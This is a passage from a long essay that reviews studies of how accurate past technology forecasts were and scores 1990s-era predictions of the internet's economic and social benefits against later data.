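In 1933 Alfred Cowles went through 255 editorials by Hamilton, a *Wall Street Journal* editor with a reputation for successful forecasts. Hamilton had forecast 90 changes in the stock market between 1902 and 1929, and he was right about half of them. *The Seer-Sucker Theory* (Armstrong, 1980) uses this example in arguing that people pay experts a good deal for predictions of little value.

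### Wise's count of American predictions

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions that Americans made in those fifty years with what had happened since. Some predictions were about new technologies and others were about the effects of those technologies. Armstrong puts the sample at 1,556 predictions. By Wise's count, fewer than half had come true or were on their way to coming true.

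Accuracy varied by subject. Wise sorted forecasts he could judge right or wrong into 18 areas, and *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, a section of a textbook on technology forecasting, summarises the scores. In the median area 45 per cent were right, and the middle half of the areas fell between 38 and 51 per cent. The lowest score was 18 per cent for housing, based on only 22 forecasts, and the highest was 78 per cent for new materials, based on only 18. The textbook calls such results much better than chance. That is probably true, because most of the things a person could have predicted in 1900 never happened, so random guesses would have been right less than half the time, though nobody knows exactly how often.

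Expertise did little to make forecasts more accurate. Wise found that accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the particular field. Armstrong interpreted the same study as showing that people with relevant experience did slightly better than outsiders. On either reading, the advantage is too small to help anyone choose between two forecasters. Book and Frontani cite a later test in which high school seniors were as likely as industry experts to predict a technology's success.

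Wise's most important finding for benefit forecasts is that predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions of technological change. This is a reason to trust forecasts of effects less, but his summary doesn't give the size of the gap, which could be small. If the 1,556 predictions had divided evenly between the two kinds, a difference of about five percentage points would have been statistically significant.

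A gap of this kind is what one would expect. An effect forecast usually comes true only if the device works, people adopt it, and its use then changes society as the forecaster said:

chance of the effect = chance the device works × chance people adopt it if it works × chance the effect follows if they adopt it

With a 70 per cent chance at each step, the chance of the effect is only 34 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

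Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, formed a similar impression from reading many old predictions, though he did not make a formal count. He writes in *Futurism's Track Record* that futurists have been much better than educated opinion at judging what would become technically possible, but that they were often too optimistic about dates and showed little ability to predict long-term social consequences.

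### Pool and the telephone

In *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), Ithiel de Sola Pool assembled 186 predictions from a period of 65 years to learn what people had forecast about the telephone and which forecasters had done it well. He sorted the predictions into four types, which Book and Frontani later applied to the internet and which also fit the television forecasts. A later review, Elon University and Pew Research Center's *Predicting the Internet* (2020), instead looks back at eight trends from surveys of experts.

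| Type | What the forecast predicts | A television example |
|---|---|---|
| A | A particular use | Lectures would reach the home |
| B | A particular use and a change in society | One teacher would serve many classrooms, which would relieve the teacher shortage |
| C | A change in society from wide use | Television would unify the nation |
| D | Anything else | Practical television was a year or two off |

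Type B forecasts are the most useful to a scorer, who can check the predicted use and the predicted change separately. The teacher-shortage forecast, for example, failed because schools made little use of television. A type C forecast names no use, so a scorer can check only the final result, which usually has many other causes. Many of the radio and television claims that nobody can score are type C.

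Pool found it hard to identify what made some forecasters better than others. His best answer was that they considered the technology and the market together, which few of the people in his collection did. Alexander Graham Bell did so in his 1878 letter to British investors. He described a network in which wires from homes, shops and factories met at a central office, and he pointed out that customers would need no skill to use the telephone. The enthusiasts for a university of the air understood what radio could carry, but they seem not to have asked who would pay for lectures once advertisers wanted the same hours.

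### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research group, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had eight experts from a range of scientific fields grade every item independently for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002).

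The judges graded each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 was a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 was a good prediction that had come true, a 3 had not happened yet, a 4 was wrong, and a 5 meant roughly "What were they thinking?" Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower. This rule is fairly strict, since a forecast failed if seven judges gave it a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, for an average of 2.125.

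*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45 of the 100 forecasts passed. The judges gave their best grades to the forecasts of cheap high-capacity communication, widespread use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts to homes, and various uses of lasers. They gave their worst grades to those of human hibernation (one for short periods and one for long), nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and cheap missile defence.

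Forecasts about computers and communication were about 80 per cent correct. None of the other eight fields did better than 50 per cent. They included health, defence, the environment and lifestyle (Bell Labs' summary of the study, 2002). Albright's explanation is that computers and communication equipment were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967 and continued to do so, while forecasters in other fields had no such trend to extend.

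Kahn and Wiener were also much too confident. They wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates on their list. This is ambiguous, but Muehlhauser found a clue in their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they gave even odds, "give or take a factor of five". Odds of five to one in favour are a probability of 83 per cent. If they thought the items on the first list were more likely, they must have given each one a better than 83 per cent chance. Muehlhauser notes that untrained people who say they are 90 per cent sure of their answers to fairly hard general knowledge questions tend to be right 70 to 80 per cent of the time, a much smaller error than Kahn and Wiener's.

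Nearly everything on the list is a technology or adoption forecast. Radio, television, the internet and social media all belong to the field in which Kahn and Wiener were most accurate. Forecasters who are right about devices may well earn a reputation that leads people to trust their promises about society, which deserve much less confidence.

### Forecasting methods and time horizons

Later studies looked for the features that make a forecast more accurate. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013) tested nine and found that only two mattered, the method and the time horizon. Forecasts based on numerical data were more accurate than others, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Experts had the highest share of predictions that eventually came true, so they seemed best at judging whether something would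 happen, while numerical methods gave the most accurate timing. Predicted dates were as likely to be too late as too early.

That study grew out of a project for the US Defense Department. The consulting firm behind the project later extended the work to population, economics and other subjects in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018). The report covers 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, all with forecasts looking ten years or more ahead. Carie Mullins and her colleagues found 761 forecasts specific enough to assess and established what had happened for 435 of them.

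A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast period before or after the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 about 2000 therefore succeeded if the event happened in any year from 1997 to 2003. About 35 per cent of the forecasts succeeded.

| Method | Forecasts checked | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a trend, with numbers | 80 | 48% |
| Extending a trend, without numbers | 37 | 41% |
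| Computer or mathematical models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 61 | 16% |

The low score for experts is less damning than it looks because nearly all of those forecasts come from one report, which the RAND Corporation published in 1964. Some of the report's wording is also puzzling. For example, it predicted that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although the US Army had introduced the bazooka in 1942.

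Unlike Fye and colleagues, Mullins found that longer forecasts succeeded as often as shorter ones. One reason may be that she had no forecasts shorter than ten years. Another is that the 30 per cent rule is more lenient on longer forecasts, since it allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a thirty-year one. Equal success rates under this rule mean that the longer forecasts missed by more years.

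The results by subject give Wise's finding weak support. Forecasts about technology succeeded 37 per cent of the time, and those about the economy less than 20 per cent. But most economic forecasts came from scenarios, a weak method in general. Forecasts about population also did better than those about technology, with the highest success rate of any subject, at 41 per cent. Population changes slowly, and most people who will be alive in 20 years have already been born.

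The rules also excluded causal forecasts and any that used vague words such as "perhaps". Sarnoff's hope for a finer understanding between peoples would have been excluded for its vague wording. Mickelson's promise that television would give Americans a clearer understanding of political issues would have been excluded as a causal forecast, as would most forecasts of benefits. The 35 per cent success rate therefore applies to the kinds of claim that are easier to check.

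### Strict and lenient graders

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this century the most important in history. Sceptics replied that people are bad at predicting the distant future. To test this objection, Karnofsky asked Arb Research, a small firm, to grade the nonfiction predictions of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions.

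Arb searched about a third of the nonfiction of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein and gave each prediction two points if it was clearly right, one if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and none if it was clearly wrong. It also rated how difficult each prediction was, from those already generally known to those with no trend behind them. Karnofsky (2022) reports in *The track record of futurists seems ... fine* that Asimov got about half of his predictions right, many of them far from obvious. Clarke had a similar rate with less impressive successes, and Heinlein got about 35 per cent right. Nearly all of the predictions looked at least 30 years ahead.

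One of Heinlein's predictions shows how much a score depends on the grader. In 1949 he predicted that a continent-wide radar net run by an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb first marked this as correct because aircraft have autopilots. A reader objected that Heinlein had meant active control by a central computer, which does not exist, and Arb changed the mark to ambiguous. The reader still thought it was a complete miss and, by the wording of the forecast, was right. The same prediction could thus earn two points, one or none.

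In *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (Luu, 2022), Dan Luu took forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions as written, applying a strict standard throughout. Several forecasters were too vague to score. Of the others, Patrick Dixon had the highest accuracy, at 10 per cent, and the physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 per cent. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has claimed 86 per cent accuracy for himself, which a supporter broke down as 115 correct predictions and 12 "essentially correct" ones out of 147. Luu checked the list the supporter cited and found that 7 per cent were correct.

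Luu and Karnofsky disagree partly because they graded different people, and professional futurists may have more to gain from bold claims than novelists do. They also used different standards. Luu complains that Karnofsky's assessment of Kurzweil relied on a count that grouped "weakly true" predictions with true ones, although a weakly true prediction is false as written. The choice of standard can change a score considerably. Luu graded nine predictions that the software engineer Steve Yegge made in 2004, and Yegge scored 4.5, or 50 per cent, under the strict rule. With credit for being right about the general direction, he scored seven or eight, or 78 to 89 per cent. Yegge himself thought people had judged his predictions too generously.

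A forecaster can also score well because the questions were easy. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning 23 bets out of 23, mostly by taking the safe side against other people's rash claims. His judgement is clearly good, but someone who bets this way will almost never predict a major change before it is obvious. Arb's difficulty ratings are a sensible way to address this problem, although graders can disagree about those too.

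Luu also thinks the more accurate forecasters knew their subjects deeply, which seems to conflict with Wise's finding on expertise. But he picked those forecasters from memory because they had been right, and he admits that this could bias the comparison. Wise's sample is much larger and did not depend on who turned out to be right.

People who grade their own forecasts tend to be the most lenient. In *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts? More Accurate than You Might Think* (Hines, 2009), the futurist Andy Hines reviewed 107 forecasts for 2025 that he and two colleagues had published in 1997. His grades were "already happening", "coming soon", "on track" and "needs a boost", with none for a forecast that was wrong.

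The team had forecast that energy use per person in advanced countries would fall to 66 per cent of its 1990 level. Hines rated this "on track", while conceding that it would not happen if present trends continued. He hoped that rising prices and a growing sense of limits would change those trends. He also rated the next forecast, of a 60 per cent rise in the rest of the world, "on track", because he expected present trends there to continue. Applied strictly, his own scale would have put the first forecast under "needs a boost", which he defined as not currently on course but still plausible. That forecast has since failed by a wide margin. Americans, for example, still used roughly four-fifths as much energy per person in 2023 as in 1990.

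Outside reviewers can be lenient too. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports a 2007 count in which about 80 per cent of the forecasts in H. G. Wells's *Anticipations* (1901) were "at least partly" right. Many of these would presumably count as "delivered late or in part" under the verdicts used for electricity, radio and television, so the 80 per cent cannot be compared with Albright's 45 per cent.

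Language models may reduce the work of applying one standard to many forecasters. Arb's project took about eight weeks of work. For *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer of the forecasting group Sage used OpenAI's o1 model to find and score the predictions in one newspaper article by Asimov. The model found 10 of the 14 predictions that Arb had listed and gave 7 of those 10 the same score. Where the scores differed, the model's were generally harsher. Ten predictions are too few to establish much, and some of the agreement arose because Spicer had adjusted his instructions to bring the scores closer to Arb's. He also told the model to extract only predictions related to technology. Grading a promise about education or peace would be harder, because it also requires judging what would have happened without the technology.

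## The internet from 1993 and the promise of economic gains

Forecasts about the internet's effect on the economy often gave the size and date of the benefit, so they can be scored, unlike many of the forecasts about radio and television. The best known are in *The National Information Infrastructure* (1993), the Clinton administration's "agenda for action" on a national network of telephones, computers, databases and televisions. Private companies would build most of the network. They were already investing more than $50 billion a year in telecommunications, while the government planned to spend $1–2 billion a year.

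The administration took its estimate of the economic gain from the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington research group. The institute had concluded that "accelerated deployment" of the network would "increase GDP by $194 - $321 billion to GNP by the year 2007" and raise productivity by 20 to 40 per cent. The sentence is garbled, since GDP and GNP are different measures. It also leaves out which year's prices the dollars are in, and whether they are a gain in 2007 alone or a total up to then. Most importantly, the word "accelerated" means that the institute was comparing a fast rollout with a slower one, which is a much smaller difference than between having an internet and not having one.

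Two years later, the Commerce Department report *Connecting the Nation* (Gonzalez, 1995) repeated both figures. Its main text left out the institute's name, and its note cited an official's speech at a computer trade show in Las Vegas.

### The 1993 figures against the official data

American GDP rose from about $6.9 trillion in 1993 to $14.5 trillion in 2007. The promised gain was between 1.3 and 2.2 per cent of 2007 GDP, and about 3 or 4 per cent of the increase. GDP would have grown by far more than $321 billion with or without a network, so we can learn almost nothing from the raw dollar figure.

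The productivity forecast looks remarkably good at first. Compounding the yearly rates in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor productivity growth* gives a rise of 41 per cent between 1993 and 2007, just above the top of the forecast range. But productivity had been rising long before 1993, and most of the 41 per cent would have come from the earlier trend alone. Rivlin and Litan (2001), in *The Economy and the Internet*, put growth between 1973 and 1995 at 1.4 per cent a year. Over 14 years, that rate gives 21 per cent:

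1.408 ÷ 1.014¹⁴ = 1.408 ÷ 1.215 ≈ 1.16

Productivity in 2007 was therefore about 16 per cent higher than it would have been under the old trend. This figure depends on which trend one uses as the baseline. The other two rates below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contributions to labor productivity growth*.

| Earlier trend | Growth a year | Expected rise, 1993–2007 | Actual level above trend in 2007 |
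|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–95 | 1.4% | 21% | 16% |
| 1981–97 | 1.7% | 27% | 11% |
| 1948–2018 | 2.2% | 36% | 4% |

The third row is the least suitable, because its average includes the years in question.

Information technology caused only part of the excess. Federal Reserve economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel credited it with about two-thirds of the acceleration in productivity during the 1990s. If that share held until 2007, information technology raised productivity by 7 to 11 per cent. This figure includes gains from everything from faster chips to accounting software, so the internet must have contributed less, and building it faster must have contributed less still.

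The productivity claim is rated "not delivered". A gain of even 20 per cent would require that productivity would have grown by less than 1.2 per cent a year without the faster rollout, and that the rollout accounted for all growth above that. The dollar claim is more plausible, since it requires an effect only an eighth to a third as large as that of information technology. But it cannot be scored, because nobody observed the slower rollout and the administration never said how fast "accelerated" was.

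Larger estimates are easy to find. Shapiro and Mathur (2011), in *The Contributions of Information and Communication Technologies To American Growth, Productivity, Jobs*, credit the information and communications technology sector with about $1 trillion of GDP in 2009, or 7.1 per cent. That figure combines the sector's size with its benefits to other industries, but not all of it is a net gain, because many of the sector's workers would have produced something else if it had not existed. Furchtgott-Roth and Li (2014), in *The Contribution of the Information, Communications, and Technology Sector to the Growth*, attribute 19 per cent of the growth in gross output between 1997 and 2002 to the sector, or $582 billion in 2013 dollars. Hudson Institute's *How Much Is the Internet Worth to the U.S. Economy?* (2014) puts the contribution over the following five years at $340 billion. But gross output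 counts a chip when its maker sells it and again in the price of the computer.

### Whether the two estimates agree

The institute's two estimates are hard to reconcile. If people work the same hours and produce 20 per cent more in each, GDP also rises by about 20 per cent. A productivity gain of 20 to 40 per cent would have accounted for $2.4 to $4.1 trillion of GDP in 2007, which is 12 or 13 times the dollar forecast. If the forecast was in 1993 prices, the difference is still about ninefold. A large fall in working hours could explain it, but the administration was promising more jobs.

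The institute may have meant productivity *growth*. Growth 20 to 40 per cent faster than 1.4 per cent a year is 1.7 to 2.0 per cent, which would have left productivity 4 to 8 per cent higher by 2007. That is still two to four times the dollar estimate, but the two are comparable, and the forecast would have been sensible. However, the administration printed the stronger claim and the Commerce Department repeated it two years later, although dividing one number by the other would have exposed the problem in 1993.

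The agenda also included a forecast by the Computer Systems Policy Project, a lobbying group for computer makers, of "as much as" $300 billion a year in new sales. This forecast cannot be scored because it had no date and some new sales replace old ones. The agenda also said that industry experts thought a new family of mobile services could create up to 300,000 jobs in 10 to 15 years. *Telecommunications @ the Millennium* reports 230,000 new jobs since 1996, but that figure covers the whole telecommunications industry, which lost many of those jobs after 2001. American mobile carriers employed roughly 40,000 people in 1993 and a little over 250,000 in 2007. The jobs forecast therefore counts as "delivered late or in part".

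Another promise was that people could live almost anywhere and "telecommute". Gonzalez cited an estimate of 30 million telecommuters by 2001. In 2019 only about 6 per cent of American workers worked mainly from home. That share tripled during the pandemic, nearly three decades after the promise, and most jobs still cannot be done from home.

### The productivity surge

Productivity growth roughly doubled in the second half of the 1990s, and Rivlin and Litan write that virtually no one had anticipated it. A press article from November 1993, now in an archive at Elon University, came close by predicting that investment in telecommunications would raise productivity, and with it real incomes.

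Jorgenson and Stiroh's *Raising the Speed Limit* (2000) attributed the faster growth of output to rapid investment, more hours worked and higher total factor productivity. Much of the faster growth began with semiconductors. As chips became cheaper, computer prices fell faster, by about 16 per cent a year in the early 1990s and 32 per cent a year in the late 1990s. Firms bought far more equipment, which raised output per hour, and some also reorganised their work around it. The 1993 article described the mechanism correctly, but computers and software contributed much more than telecommunications equipment did. Its forecast scores "delivered late or in part".

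The consulting firm McKinsey found in 2001 that six of 59 sectors accounted for nearly all of the net acceleration in productivity growth, including retail, wholesale, and the makers of chips and computers. In retail, the main cause was Wal-Mart and the competitors that copied its methods, which relied on large stores and barcodes as much as on computer networks. Online shops made about 1 per cent of retail sales in early 2000.

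Forecasters who had missed the start of the surge also misjudged its end. Around 2000 the two main official forecasters, the Congressional Budget Office and the Office of Management and Budget, expected productivity growth to slow to about 2 per cent by 2010. Optimists replied that both offices had missed the boom. For a few years the optimists seemed right. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that the surge persisted through the 2001 recession and strengthened in 2002, when productivity grew by 4.3 per cent. In December 2004 Jorgenson, Stiroh and Mun Ho projected growth of 2.6 per cent a year for the next decade.

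*What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* (2017) reports that business productivity grew by 3.22 per cent a year from 1995 to 2004 and by 1.33 per cent a year from 2004 to 2015. From 2011 to 2018, growth averaged only 0.8 per cent. The official forecasters correctly predicted a slowdown, but it came later and was larger than they expected.

### Explanations for the slowdown

The economist Robert Gordon was the best-known sceptic during the boom. In 2000 he argued that the benefits of computers had been largely confined to the industry that made them, and ranked the internet thirteenth among the major innovations of the previous century. The strong productivity growth of 2001 to 2004, much of it in industries that used computers, counted against the first claim. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) he gave a better explanation of why the gains were limited. Offices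 had replaced paper with electronic files, electronic catalogues and email, and shops had installed scanners. These changes each raised productivity only once, and most firms had made them by about 2004.

The Congressional Research Service (2019) lists a related view among several hypotheses, that growth simply returned to its 1974–1995 norm. This describes the slowdown more than it explains it, but it shifts the question from why growth slowed to why it had surged. The 2008 financial crisis can't be the whole cause of the slowdown, because growth had already fallen to 1.1 per cent in 2006.

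Investment explains part of the fall. Growth in capital per hour worked added 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth from 1997 to 2005, but only 0.7 afterwards. Conversable Economist's *The US Productivity Slowdown After 2005* (2021) quotes the official estimate that this decline accounts for 34 per cent of the slowdown. Most of the rest is slower growth in total factor productivity. Economists measure that as the growth capital and labour don't explain, so it shows the size of the shortfall but doesn't identify the cause.

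Other economists think the slowdown is partly an illusion. In *Why GDP and productivity growth may be underestimated*, Mandel (2015) argues that official statistics have large and growing gaps in how they count data. Statisticians do miss things, as they did with the falling price of light. But they also missed things before 2004, so mismeasurement explains the slowdown only if the error grew. The error would also have to be very large, since Sprague (2021) puts the output lost since 2005 at $10.9 trillion. In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017), Chad Syverson showed that productivity also slowed in many other rich countries, and that the size of the slowdown was unrelated to how much they produced or used information technology. If the missing growth were in free digital services, the countries that used information technology most should have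 had the largest apparent slowdowns.

The internet's larger economic gains may still be to come, just as the larger gains from electric motors came decades after the first ones reached factories. But a forecaster can say this about any disappointing technology, and later gains would not make a forecast for 2007 correct.

Gordon's account, together with the fall in investment, seems the most convincing for the United States. If it is right, anyone who extended the late-1990s trend treated a one-time change as a permanent rate. Charles Ferguson made a different mistake in a Brookings Institution brief, summarised by the regional development group SSTI. He warned that failing to improve broadband could lower the country's productivity by 1 per cent a year or more. Broadband became many times faster, but productivity growth still fell by almost two percentage points.

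### Health savings

In 1992 the consulting firm Arthur D. Little concluded that using selected telecommunications applications nationwide could cut American health spending by more than $36 billion a year. The 1993 agenda gave a range of $36 to $100 billion, and Gonzalez repeated the lower figure, which was nearly 4 per cent of US health spending in 1994. The agenda also cited a public health specialist who expected savings of $40 to $60 billion from home computer systems that would help people decide whether they needed a doctor, even if people used them only a quarter to a third of the time.

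A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. The agenda's baseline had health spending reaching 19 per cent of GDP by 2000 under existing policies, but the actual share was about 13 per cent. The difference was more than $500 billion a year, several times the promised savings. Economists mostly attribute it to a fast-growing economy and managed care, in which insurers limited fees and treatments.

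Better tests showed little sign of savings. Leila Agha followed Medicare patients at hospitals that adopted health information technology between 1998 and 2005. In *The Effects of Health Information Technology on the Costs and Quality of Medical Care* (2014), she reported that spending initially rose by about 1.3 per cent and that there were still no savings five years later. The claim of $36 to $100 billion is rated "not delivered".

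Rivlin and Litan report a projection by Patricia Danzon and Michael Furukawa that moving insurance claims to the web could save $20 billion a year. A paper claim cost $10 to $15 to process, an electronic one $2 to $4, and a web-based one perhaps 2 to 4 cents. Insurers now receive nearly all claims electronically. Yet in 2018 Phillip Tseng, Robert Kaplan and colleagues found that billing for an ordinary primary care visit still cost a large academic health system about $20, because staff had to code the treatment, check it against each insurer's rules and deal with refused claims. Sending claims did become cheaper, so "delivered late or in part" seems a fair rating for this projection.

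The most influential forecast came from the RAND Corporation. In *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care?* (2005), Richard Hillestad and colleagues estimated that electronic records could eventually save more than $81 billion a year through greater efficiency and safety. Companies that sold such systems, including Cerner and General Electric, helped pay for the study. The researchers estimated potential savings, and they generally attributed earlier findings of no benefit to poor implementation. The Congressional Budget Office criticised that choice in 2008. In 2009 Congress approved roughly $30 billion in incentives for doctors and hospitals to adopt electronic records.

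RAND returned to the question in 2013. Arthur Kellermann and Spencer Jones wrote in *What It Will Take to Achieve the As-Yet-Unfulfilled Promises of Health Information Technology* that adoption had been slow, the systems were hard to use and could not easily exchange records, and hospitals had not redesigned their work around them. Annual health spending had meanwhile risen from about $2 trillion to $2.8 trillion, though that rise alone does not show that electronic records saved no money.

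Hillestad and colleagues said in 2005 that the savings required connected systems, effective use and related changes to health care. Nearly all hospitals had electronic records by 2015, but many still could not exchange them easily. The RAND forecast therefore counts as "condition not met". It's a close call, since almost any failure could be blamed on a lack of "effective use". But David Dranove, Chris Forman and colleagues found some independent support for the condition. Costs fell after three years at hospitals in places with plenty of computing expertise, and rose at others.

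### Consumer gains from broadband and free services

Unlike the forecasts so far, *The $500 Billion Opportunity* (Crandall and Jackson, 2001) predicted consumer surplus, the value of a service beyond its price. Crandall and Jackson, with support from the telephone company Verizon, expected home broadband to produce a surplus of about $100 billion a year if half of households had it, and $300 billion or more if 94 per cent did, which might take 15 to 25 years.

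They reached the figure in two ways. First, they assumed how many households would buy broadband at each price, and added up how much more than $40 a month each would have paid. Second, they added up separate benefits, such as easier shopping ($74–257 billion), entertainment ($77–142 billion) and less commuting ($30 billion). The totals were similar, at $297–460 billion and $272–520 billion, but both relied on guesses about services that barely existed. The $500 billion in the title was the present value of rolling broadband out faster. *Measuring Broadband's Economic Impact* (Lehr, Osorio and colleagues, 2006) listed the forecast as $500 billion of GDP by 2006, which is a different claim.

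Shane Greenstein and Ryan McDevitt found in *The Broadband Bonus* that broadband had created only $4.8 to $6.7 billion of consumer surplus by 2006, when almost half of households had it. That is about a twentieth of Crandall and Jackson's figure for that level of adoption. The Technology Policy Institute's *The Broadband Bonus* explains that most studies credit broadband with all the gains from the internet, whereas Greenstein counted only the improvement over dial-up. His approach is right for judging a subsidy for faster lines, but it excludes most of the value of being online.

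*Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being* (2019), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers, is the best-known attempt to measure that value. The researchers asked people whether they would keep a service or give it up for a set time in return for a sum of money, which varied from person to person. The share who kept the service at each price gives a demand curve, and the median value is the sum that half of them refused. For Facebook, the researchers enforced the choices of some randomly selected participants. The median user wanted about $48 to give up Facebook for a month in 2016 and $38 in 2017.

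The choices about whole categories of service were hypothetical, and the values were far larger. The median American wanted $17,530 to go without search engines for a year, $8,414 for email, $3,648 for online maps and $322 for social media. The values for the categories the researchers tested add up to about $32,000, roughly the median American's income that year.

The values can't strictly be added together, because people priced each loss assuming they would keep everything else. But the total does suggest that the answers reflect something other than ordinary spending power. People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Cass Sunstein found that people demanded a median of $59 to give up Facebook for a month, but would pay only $1 to keep it. Experiments that pay people to leave social media also raise the question of whether users judge its value correctly.

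The survey also measures what people would lose if search engines suddenly disappeared, which is likely to be much more than they have gained from them since 1993. Someone who lost search engines today would have to manage without many of the travel agencies and printed telephone directories that people once used. If search engines had never existed, those services would have survived and probably improved.

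Later estimates were lower but still substantial. In *The Digital Welfare of Nations* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, some of whom worked for Meta, used experiments with real payments to measure how much nearly 40,000 people in 13 countries valued ten digital goods. They estimated a gain of more than $2.5 trillion a year, or about 6 per cent of the countries' combined GDP, with proportionally larger gains for poorer people. If the United States gained the same share of GDP over 20 years, that would add about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth, or about a sixth of the slowdown.

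These estimates are the strongest reason to think that scorers undercount the internet's benefits. They don't change the verdict on a forecast about productivity, but they do matter for Crandall and Jackson's $300 billion forecast, which looks far too high by Greenstein and McDevitt's method and perhaps too low by Brynjolfsson's. Much of the value now also reaches people through mobile phones rather than home broadband. The forecast can't be scored because the estimates are so far apart.

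### Verdicts on the economic forecasts

| Claim | Forecaster | What followed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faster rollout would add $194–321 billion to GDP by 2007 | Economic Strategy Institute, cited in 1993 | The sum is plausible, but nobody observed a slower rollout | Cannot be scored |
| A faster rollout would raise productivity by 20–40 per cent | Economic Strategy Institute, cited in 1993 | Productivity rose 41 per cent, most of it in line with the earlier trend | Not delivered |
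| The network would create up to $300 billion a year in new sales | Computer Systems Policy Project, cited in 1993 | The claim had no date, and some sales replaced others | Cannot be scored |
| New mobile services would create up to 300,000 jobs | Industry experts, cited in 1993 | Mobile carriers added over 200,000 jobs by 2007 | Delivered late or in part |
| People could live almost anywhere and telecommute | Clinton administration, 1993 | Working from home became common after 2020, for some jobs | Delivered late or in part |
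| Telecommunications investment would raise productivity and incomes | Press article, 1993 | Both rose in the late 1990s, mainly because of computers and software | Delivered late or in part |
| Telecommunications would cut health costs by $36–100 billion a year | Arthur D. Little and others, 1992–93 | Studies found no savings of this size | Not delivered |
| Online claims would save $20 billion a year | Danzon and Furukawa, 2000 | Sending claims became cheaper, but billing remained expensive | Delivered late or in part |
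| The internet would save businesses and government over $200 billion a year | Rivlin and Litan, 2001 | Nobody can separate its savings from those of other changes | Cannot be scored |
| Universal broadband would bring consumers $300 billion or more a year | Crandall and Jackson, 2001 | Estimates differ enormously with the method | Cannot be scored |
| Electronic records would save over $81 billion a year | RAND, 2005 | Hospitals adopted records that they could not easily exchange | Condition not met |

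## The internet from 1993 and the promise of democracy, tolerance and learning

Economic forecasts about the internet usually included figures, but forecasts that it would improve politics and education rarely did, as the Elon University collection of press predictions shows. Book and Frontani and their students searched a newspaper database for words such as "internet" and "information superhighway", and drew heavily on the *New York Times*, *Wired* and Negroponte's book *Being Digital* (1995). They classified each prediction by author, subject and Pool's four types, and agreed on at least 89 per cent of the classifications. The collection nominally covers 1993 to 1995, but its appendix includes items from as early as 1990.

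The predictions fell into nine themes. Six were that the internet would transform society, the economy, schools and the professions, make the world smaller, and bring new hardware and software. The other three were content, security and privacy, and the need for a reliable network. The largest group was general statements about society. The telephone forecasters Pool studied wrote mostly about economics, while internet forecasters wrote more about what would happen once everyone could share information.

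Book and Frontani considered most of the predictions too vague to grade but still concluded that the "forecasters were right". They reasoned that the internet had changed the flow of information, made Americans more global, strengthened special-interest groups and let people buy books and airline tickets. Only the claim about shopping is easy to check, and none of the four changes shows that society became better.

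Several predictions were about political freedom. A newspaper reporter in St. Louis expected ordinary Americans to have access to more information than the president then had, which would lead to "a much higher level of participatory democracy". John Perry Barlow, a writer and campaigner for online freedom, thought censorship of the internet was technically impossible. Others were less hopeful. Stewart Baker predicted that foreign governments would look "quite unapologetically for ways to control it", and the engineer David Hayes feared that filters built to stop unwelcome messages would also block unpopular political views.

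### Gore in 1994 and Clinton in 2000

On 21 March 1994 Vice President Al Gore asked a United Nations telecommunications conference in Buenos Aires to help build a "Global Information Infrastructure" (official text in Gore, 1994, *Inauguration of the First World Telecommunication Development Conference (WTDC-94)*). He opened with a passage from Nathaniel Hawthorne's 1851 novel *The House of the Seven Gables*, in which electricity turns the world into "a great nerve". Gore said the network would greatly increase citizens' participation in decisions and foresaw "a new Athenian Age of democracy". According to a *New York Times* report in the archive at Elon University, he also expected families and friends to overcome "the barriers of time and distance", and he offered no American money.

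The claim about families and friends is rated "delivered". An international call from the United States cost roughly a dollar a minute in 1994, and most people with an internet connection can now make a video call abroad at almost no extra cost.

President Bill Clinton made a narrower claim on 8 March 2000, in *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*. He was asking Congress to approve permanent normal trade relations with China, so he had a reason to sound hopeful. CFR Education's *Primary Sources from Post-Cold War Engagement with China* calls the speech the clearest statement of his theory that economic integration would eventually change China's politics. Clinton said that liberty would "spread by cell phone and cable modem" and compared China's efforts to control the internet to nailing Jell-O to the wall. He conceded that joining the World Trade Organization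 would not guarantee political reform.

Clinton also predicted that China would have more than 20 million internet users by the end of the year. The official Chinese count was 22.5 million. China now has over a billion users, and its government still controls what they can easily see. Clinton's forecast was accurate, as was Cerf's forecast of 300 million users worldwide, but neither showed what the social effect would be.

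### Internet freedom and democracy up to 2026

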